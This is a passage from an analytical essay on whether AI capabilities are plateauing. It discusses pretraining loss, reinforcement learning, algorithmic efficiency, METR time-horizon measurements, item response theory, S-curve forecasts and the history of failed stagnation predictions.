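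Computer processors went through this kind of change in the mid-2000s. For decades, manufacturers had made them faster largely by raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. Smaller transistors needed less voltage, which limited the heat as clock speeds rose. Eventually manufacturers could hardly lower the voltage further, because the transistors leaked too much current. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz, but in October 2004 it canceled a planned 4-gigahertz version. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 gigahertz.

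Manufacturers began putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. A core that runs at 80% of the old speed and needs 80% of the old voltage uses 0.8² × 0.8, or about 51%, of the old power. Two such cores therefore need about as much power as the old one, and together they can do 1.6 times the work. Graphics cards had far more cores. Each of the GTX 580 cards used to train AlexNet had 512, running at about 1.5 gigahertz, less than half the speed of a late Pentium 4.

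More cores help only if a program can divide its work into parts that run at the same time. *Computer Architecture*, the standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, estimates that processor performance on ordinary programs grew about 52% a year until 2003 and 23% a year for the next eight years. Neural networks are easy to divide this way, and their speed grew far more. Anyone who predicted in 2004 that clock speeds would stall was right, but the effect on users depended on the programs they ran.

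### From GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI made a similar switch when its pretraining loss stopped falling. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), an AI-written Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article on pretraining loss, lists the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
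| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. The two models had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it came from inference compute.

Pretraining still improved models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, but it was very expensive and scored 12 points lower than o3. Similarly, according to oaoage, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

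Someone who predicted in May 2024 that the loss of OpenAI's main models would hardly change for a year would have been right, but badly wrong to conclude that the models' capabilities would stall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. That was five months before OpenAI previewed o1, so either the date is imprecise or something else also helped. The scores probably also overstate how much reinforcement learning improved capabilities, because benchmarks mostly use questions with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best.

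The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 involves only two models, but Ivanov used his 19 open-weight models to estimate how fast scores rise when pretraining loss stays the same. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. By this estimate, if pretraining had stopped improving, other improvements would have kept scores rising at about half the rate.

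Half speed is a large slowdown but not a plateau. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies, as Ivanov warns, especially if they could improve their models only by other methods. They might then spend more on those methods and do better than half speed, or use up the easy gains and do worse.

This question is now practical because Pachocki published OpenAI's losses as part of a proposal for AI companies to agree on common limits. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on pretraining loss alone would be a deliberate scaling wall. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that companies would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning and would use the delay to find better ways to train.

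The first step of the argument failed here as well, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again in 2026.

### If compute grew more slowly

A shortage of training compute could slow both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but developers also reduce the compute they need for a given result by improving their methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that this *algorithmic efficiency* was rising about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 600 chips this year would take about 100 of the same chips next year.

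Training compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2024, and other progress had the same effect as a further sixfold increase. Together, they were equivalent to 4 × 6 = 24 times as much compute each year. Each doubling brings a roughly similar gain in capability, so the growth can be measured in doublings. Fourfold growth is 2 doublings and sixfold growth is about 2.58, for a total of about 4.58 a year.

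| Scenario | Doublings from compute | Doublings from algorithms | Total per year | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 2 | 2.58 | 4.58 | none |
| Compute only doubles each year | 1 | 2.58 | 3.58 | 22% |
| Compute stops growing | 0 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 44% |
| Algorithms stop improving | 2 | 0 | 2 | 56% |

If compute doubles once a year instead of twice, progress slows by about 22%, a change people would notice but few would call a plateau.

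A serious objection to the table is that its two middle columns are not independent. Researchers find better algorithms by training models to test their ideas, and that takes compute. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that makes the dependence explicit:

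rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

If compute doubles in a year instead of quadrupling, a company ends the year with half the compute it would otherwise have had. If it cuts experiments in proportion, software progress falls to 0.5^0.45, or 73%, of its former rate. Algorithms then contribute about 1.89 doublings a year instead of 2.58, and total progress is 37% slower instead of 22%. After a second such year, it is 48% slower. The exponents are rough, and a company could protect its experiments by making its final training runs smaller, but a long compute shortage would probably slow progress more than the table suggests.

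### When there was no substitute

In the late 1980s, it was largely true that no other method would make up for the limits of expert systems, then the leading method. Customers who gave up on them could not buy another kind of AI that did the same work. Researchers already knew how to train neural networks by backpropagation, but the data and hardware for anything like AlexNet would not exist for more than twenty years.

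Even then, the claim was not true of every task, since speech recognition and translation kept advancing with statistical methods.

By contrast, when the press reported in late 2024 that OpenAI's next large model was a disappointment, OpenAI had already been showing o1 to the public for two months. Outsiders couldn't know how much reinforcement learning would improve models, but they could see that this possible substitute was already working.

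### Whether new methods will keep coming

Many current skeptics accept that AI has found substitutes so far. They argue that new ideas will become too hard to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains a model that economists use for this:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- L is the amount of research labor, and δ is how productive it is.
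- λ is at most 1. The lower it is, the more researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β is above 0. The higher it is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5. Once A has risen a hundredfold, the same researchers produce only a tenth of the original percentage growth rate, because 100^(−0.5) = 0.1. Keeping up the original rate would take a hundred times as many researchers. At sixfold growth a year, A would rise a hundredfold in about two and a half years, which is too fast for hiring to keep up.

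AI could change this by doing the research itself. If AI did all of it, making AI more efficient would yield more research labor from the same chips. In Ord's version, L equals compute times A, so the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. With fixed compute, percentage growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. The disagreement is largely about whether λ or β is greater and how much of the research AI can do.

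In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified picture, a self-sustaining loop would turn a gain of 10 points into another gain of 10, while Naam's loop would turn it into a gain of 1 or 2, then a fraction of a point. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down.

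Naam argues against a runaway intelligence explosion. He still expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies, and he says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His argument would support a plateau only if developers also stopped adding people and chips.

A 2026 preprint covering 7.2 million papers raises a different concern, that researchers' attention is narrowing. This would matter because substitutes tend to come from work that most of the field is ignoring. A handful of groups kept neural network research going through the 2000s, and a field with fewer such groups would have fewer alternatives if its main method stalled. But a large field can neglect an idea and still have more people working on it than Hinton's small program had in 2004.

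### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI-assisted research comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure measures how much of the work the AI does, which may be very different from how much faster the research goes.

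To estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

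The estimate depends heavily on which models METR includes and how it analyzes the data. Scores on AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that guess, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help.

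Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that new methods are not about to run out, at least at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. He also points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace.

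METR's finding is consistent with Naam's argument. AI can double the speed of research without that speed rising further, if each improvement in AI contributes too little to the next. The finding does count against an immediate slowdown, because if new ideas were quickly running out, progress should have slowed even with better tools.

Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes its cause. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In the formula he uses, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor if compute stays the same, but only twice as much labor and compute if both grow. After allowing for extra compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If he is right, finding the next method still depends on buying more chips, and a financial crash could slow both scaling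 and the search for substitutes.

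## Telling a plateau from test ceilings and noise

Arguments about whether AI progress is slowing down or speeding up rely mostly on test scores, which can mislead in both directions. Steady improvement looks like a stall on a test that has become too easy, and like a sudden leap on one that used to be too hard. Long gaps between releases and wide margins of error can also create false pauses and jumps.

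### Scores near the top of a test

*Item response theory*, which exam designers use, separates the ability of the person or model taking a test from the difficulty of the questions. A common version is

score = σ(a(ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The score is the probability of a right answer, and a sets how sharply a question separates strong test takers from weak ones. Here is what happens when a is 1 and ability rises in equal steps:

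| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |

Someone who saw only the scores would report sharply diminishing returns, although ability rose by the same amount each time. On a test that is too hard, equal steps from −4 to 0 give scores of 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, which looks like acceleration.

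*Benchmark saturation* occurs when the best systems score near a test's maximum, so the test no longer separates them. MMLU, a 57-subject exam on which GPT-4 scored 86%, is a well-known example. Researchers who rechecked its questions in 2024 estimated that about 6.5% contained errors, so even a perfect model would lose marks. A harder version, MMLU-Pro, offers up to ten answer choices instead of four. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo by only a point or two on MMLU but by about nine points on MMLU-Pro.

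When a model is close to a perfect score on a test, its error rate is more informative than its score. A rise from 95% to 98% cuts the model's mistakes by more than half. But the error rate stops being informative once most of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the answer key.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids the problem of saturation by applying the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, using the values that best fit all the scores at once.

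In this invented example with two tests, each model is two units better than the one before:

| Model | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| Middle | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| New | 5 | 99% | 73% |

On the easy test alone, progress seems to slow sharply, from a gain of 22 points to a gain of 4. On the hard test, the gain seems to double. The middle model's scores link the two tests. Its log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 3 on the easy test and −1 on the hard one, so the hard test is four units harder. Once that difference is known, the new model's score on the hard test is enough to place it on the same scale as the old model.

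Epoch AI sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 is therefore 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, so the scores don't mean that Fable is 16% more capable than GPT-5. A point also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work.

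Even the comparison of gaps depends on the formula. A different formula could fit the scores about as well but stretch one end of the scale, which could make a straight trend bend. Claims that the index's growth has sped up or slowed down are therefore weaker than they look. A complete halt is easier to recognize because a record that has stopped rising is flat on any scale. But the index can't detect improvement if the best models are near the top of every test in it.

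### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty in human working time, which has no fixed maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the model's chance of completing the task.
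- t is how long the task takes a person.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is 50%.

This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on its own, since models usually finish much faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR's November 2026 update puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the longest tasks GPT-6 Astra can finish take a person about a work week.

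The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

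The pace of progress may change even when the doubling time is steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If that is right, part of the growth in horizons around 2023 and 2024 required little improvement in the models, and the same doubling time today represents more improvement.

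### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

Nothing grows exponentially forever, so skeptics often suggest that AI is on an S-curve. A simple S-curve with ceiling L is

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling and starts to flatten. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential E(t) = L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

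S / E = 1 − S / L

The S-curve is 1% below the exponential at 1% of its ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below only at half its ceiling.

Suppose the horizon doubles three times, from 1 hour to 8, on an exponential path. On an S-curve with the same early growth, the last value would be 7.9 hours if the ceiling were 800 hours and 7.3 if it were 80. A tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the last value by about 9%, while METR's estimates for individual models have usually been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. Combining many measurements gives a more precise estimate, but the data would still have to be far better to locate the ceiling this early.

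METR gives the same reason for not fitting S-curves to its data. With only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. A good exponential fit to past data also can't rule out a ceiling just ahead.

### A plateau forecast for July 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

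They first fitted a single S-curve, with an inflection point of June 6, 2025, which had already passed. They gave no ceiling, but an S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The record models released shortly before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the ceiling must have been roughly three to four hours.

Their main model has two parts:

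h = γ₁ · B(d) · (1 + γ₂ · R(d))

- d is the model's release date.
- B is the ability of the base model.
- R is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that don't use it.
- γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution.

When B and R are both S-curves, their product can look like a single exponential for years. Ge and colleagues proved more generally that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then gradually more slowly, and levels off after the last inflection point.

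The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then leveled off.

To compare curves, Ge and colleagues calculated how far each was from the measured horizons. Taking the square root of their figures gives a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
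|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This comparison favors the single S-curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. The comparison instead squares errors measured in minutes. A 10% error is 16 minutes on a horizon of 160 minutes, but half a minute on GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes. Squaring makes the larger error count about a thousand times as much, so the last few models largely determine which curve appears to fit best. Ge and colleagues chose the single S-curve to minimize squared error in minutes, and they admit that the comparison isn't fair. They also tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

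Later models quickly passed the single S-curve's ceiling. In December 2025, METR published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data used to fit the curve. That estimate had a very wide margin of error, but Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours and GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3.5 hours. Raising the ceiling in proportion would bring it to about six hours, still below the estimates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

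The two-part forecast also failed. It predicted that after July 2026, time horizons would fall below METR's old exponential trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about twice that.

Ge and colleagues allowed for new breakthroughs, and someone could argue that the faster fall in pretraining loss during 2026 was one. That would defend the model but make it very hard to test. Their stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they were right about that, since the data available in early 2026 could not rule out a plateau that summer.

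### Too few records

METR's series has fifteen record-setting models in almost seven years, which is very little data, and ten of them came out in 2024 and 2025. After GPT-3 in May 2020, the series has no new record for more than 21 months, until an improved GPT-3.5 in March 2022.

Even at the recent pace of five records a year, pauses of a few months are normal and therefore poor evidence of a plateau. If records arrived at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−5/3), or about 19%, in a given four-month period and about 8% in a six-month period.

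Companies also choose when to release their work. If a company's research improves by one point every month but it releases models only in months 0, 4 and 14, outsiders see no progress for ten months and then a ten-point jump. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that something similar explains the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

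The industry-wide record also combines companies whose progress speeds up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the Epoch Capabilities Index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025, when it doubled too. The two speedups may have had the same cause, which reached Anthropic a year later. If so, AI-assisted research would have contributed less to the acceleration METR found at Anthropic than METR supposes.

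Individual measurements are also noisy. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's time horizon, and says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so passing one or two more was enough to raise a model's horizon significantly.

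### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A curve with more adjustable parts will nearly always fit old data better, so a fairer test is how well it predicts data it hasn't been fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, applied such a test to four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks, joined with the item response formula;
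- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third allowed the line to bend at a date chosen from the data. The other five curved upward, ranging from a slight acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date.

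The procedure imitated real forecasting:

1. Fit each curve to the results up to some date.
2. Measure its errors on the results of the next six months.
3. Add one more result to the data, fit the curves again, and repeat.
4. Remove individual results to see whether a different curve would have won.

On the general index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly sped up compared with a straight line fitted from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the test couldn't show whether the pace was still increasing.

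Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem, without outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. The test is good evidence that progress had accelerated by spring 2026, but it did not compare exponential growth with an S-curve, because none of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling.

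### Why measurement got harder in 2026

The full title of METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had described several of the reasons earlier in the year. It had few tasks longer than two hours, because writing them and paying people to attempt them is very expensive. For most of the longer tasks, it had only estimates of how long people take. In May it announced that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Developers can also train their models on tasks like METR's, which may inflate the scores.

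The November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Tasks like this are closer to ordinary professional work, but they are too new to show a trend, and how far a model falls below human level doesn't show how fast it is improving.

Companies' own figures suggest a large gap between how models perform on tests and how they perform at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the time horizons implied by models' index scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for real tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is informative about how useful the models are now, but much less so about whether progress has plateaued.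 Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, although four months at one company is a short record.

A change in the pace of progress can also appear in one measure but not in others. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time. METR proposed an explanation on December 5, in a research note summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Loss measures only the first, while the two indices reflect both because models can write at length.

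Suppose better prediction added 1 point to an index in 2025 and 4 in 2026, while better use of tokens added 5 and then 2. The index would rise by 6 points each year, but the loss would barely move in 2025 and drop sharply in 2026. This fits what happened to OpenAI's models, which improved through reasoning while their loss was nearly flat. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its reports.

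### What would show a real plateau

The best scores in mathematics and software were still rising in November 2026, so the evidence below had not appeared there. For work that depends on judgment, nobody yet has a long enough series of results to tell. A convincing case for a plateau would include most of the following:

1. Scores stop rising on tests where the best models still get many valid questions wrong. A stall at 95% on an old test doesn't count.
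2. The stall lasts at least a year, and several leading companies release new flagship models during that time without setting a clear record.
3. Measures built in different ways, such as Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon, flatten together and by more than their margins of error.
4. A curve with a ceiling, fitted before the new results come in, predicts them better than a straight line fitted to the same data.
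5. Models gain little from more pretraining, more reinforcement learning or longer answers. A flat pretraining loss would not be enough.
6. Companies' unreleased models have stopped improving too. Otherwise, the public record may be flat only because companies are holding their best models back.
7. Results outside tests stop improving. One possible measure is the share of AI-written code that programmers accept. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 check in which the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. Another is the rate of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security, which METR has also begun to examine.

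## Why predictions of stagnation keep recurring

Nobody has yet produced this kind of evidence for a general plateau, but people keep forecasting one. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that the hardware researcher Tim Dettmers predicted in December 2025 that AI progress would stall by 2027.

Predictions of stagnation may recur partly because so many people write about AI that some will always be predicting a stall. Later writers also tend to remember the forecasts that failed badly. Nobody seems to have counted all the predictions, so it's hard to say whether they have become more common. Some were largely right, such as the forecast that hand-written rules would reach a limit. None of this explains why well-informed people so often went further than their evidence.

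### Promises and corrections

AAAI (2025) blames AI winters on over-promising. Critics have often been responding to promises. Dreyfus was answering Simon's forecasts, and Piekniewski predicted a winter after car companies had announced dates for driverless cars. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) attributes some of the exaggeration to AI researchers, who have credited programs with understanding or general reasoning because of faulty tests or poor data.

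But a broken promise only shows that progress was slower than someone said. A critic could say that driverless cars will take ten more years, without predicting that the whole field will stall. Promises have also been extravagant in most decades, so they can't explain why forecasts of a stall appear when they do. Thompson and colleagues based their warning of stagnation on the rising cost of computation, not on anyone's promise.

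### Limits that anyone can look up

Dettmers based his forecast partly on chips. Nvidia's Hopper generation was three times as fast as the one before it and used 1.7 times the power. The next generation, Blackwell, was 2.5 times as fast as Hopper, but again used 1.7 times the power and needed twice the chip area. Speed per watt therefore rose by about 76% with Hopper and 47% with Blackwell. Forecasters can easily find figures like these, but they can't look up the training methods that researchers will invent next year.

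People have also repeatedly predicted limits in chip manufacturing that proved wrong. Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, a process called optical lithography. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* cites a 1986 claim that the method was dead, and says such claims began even earlier. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) discusses the method's "unexpectedly long old age". According to the industry website SemiWiki, work on X-ray lithography rested on a belief that light could not print features smaller than 0.25 microns. Manufacturers eventually used light to make chips of the 14-nanometer (0.014-micron) generation. The features are larger than that name suggests, but the supposed limit was clearly wrong.

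Forecasters who expected chip lithography to stall underestimated how far engineers could stretch the existing method, ultraviolet light. This only partly fits the idea that forecasters overlook a hidden successor, because engineers already knew the likely successors. Electron beams had drawn lines less than 100 nanometers wide by 1960, but the engineer Fabian Pease points out that neither they nor X-rays displaced ultraviolet light, despite their better resolution. People who thought pretraining was finished similarly underestimated an existing method, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling quickly again in 2026.

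Counting on a successor that nobody can see is risky too. None arrived in time for the companies that had bought expert systems.

### Mistakes no person would make

In his 2022 essay in Nautilus, Marcus described a program that labeled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it was in front of the apple. Another program mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplow. Anyone can understand such examples at once, but showing that a program's error rate has fallen requires a large test.

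A critic needs only a few examples of mistakes, and there will be new ones even if the error rate falls a great deal. Suppose 100 million people each ask a chatbot one question a day. If it gets 10% of the questions wrong, it makes 10 million mistakes a day. At an error rate of 0.1%, it still makes 100,000.

In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux tested what people infer from an AI's mistakes. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics questions, and it answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. Then 911 participants earned money for accurately predicting whether ChatGPT would get a question right. Each participant made a prediction, saw how ChatGPT had done on a different question, and predicted again. Participants lowered their estimates more if ChatGPT had failed a question that people find easy. That is a sensible way to judge a person, but it was misleading here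 because ChatGPT's success on a question was unrelated to how hard people found it.

In a field experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some saw understandable mistakes, similar to explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others saw stranger ones, similar to answering that question by recommending a baby food. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group.

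Later evidence is weaker. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after errors on the most complex, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

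People also generalize less from a model's answers than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people's expectations about one question changed after they saw a model answer another. When the questions were paired at random, most people did not change their expectations. When they did generalize, they tended to become overconfident about the largest models.

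These experiments measured what members of the public think a program can do now, not whether they expect progress to stop. Expert critics also presumably know more about error rates than the participants did. The experiments therefore support this explanation only indirectly.

### Pauses between releases

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an example of slow progress that many people expected to last. On the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. At that rate, 1.25 points a year, reaching 95% would have taken another 72 years. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 88%.

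Some well-known claims of a stall also came during long gaps between record-setting models. A researcher described "a general feeling of plateau" to the BBC in January 2020, eleven months after GPT-2 came out and four months before GPT-3. Marcus published his 2022 essay in the same month that a model set a new record in METR's series for the first time since GPT-3. But records were so rare in those years that almost any date would have fallen in a gap. The reports of a slowdown in November 2024 came only two months after OpenAI previewed o1, and the complaints of August 2025 were about a new model, GPT-5.

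Predictions of stagnation may recur partly because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. In an online experiment with participants from many countries, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, 2020) showed them several weeks of real COVID-19 case numbers and asked them to predict the number some weeks later. Participants tended to guess too low, though less so if they saw raw numbers instead of a graph. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that people may be making the same mistake about AI.

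Forecasters have underestimated AI. The designers of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI development, deliberately made progress in the game faster than they expected in reality. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that this timeline, designed in 2019 and 2020, proved more accurate than they had expected. But underestimating exponential growth explains cautious forecasts better than it explains forecasts that progress will stop, because someone who underestimates growth still expects it.

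### Winters as a precedent

In 2018 Marcus warned that hype could bring another winter like the one that followed the Lighthill report. The same year, Chauvet claimed in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* that a pattern of early success followed by criticism and unexpected difficulty had recurred every thirty years since 1958. In *A brief history of AI* (2021), Toosi, Saboury and Bottino drew on two past winters to suggest how to prevent a third. In October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Ten Years after ImageNet* asked whether a new winter was coming after nearly ten years of hype.

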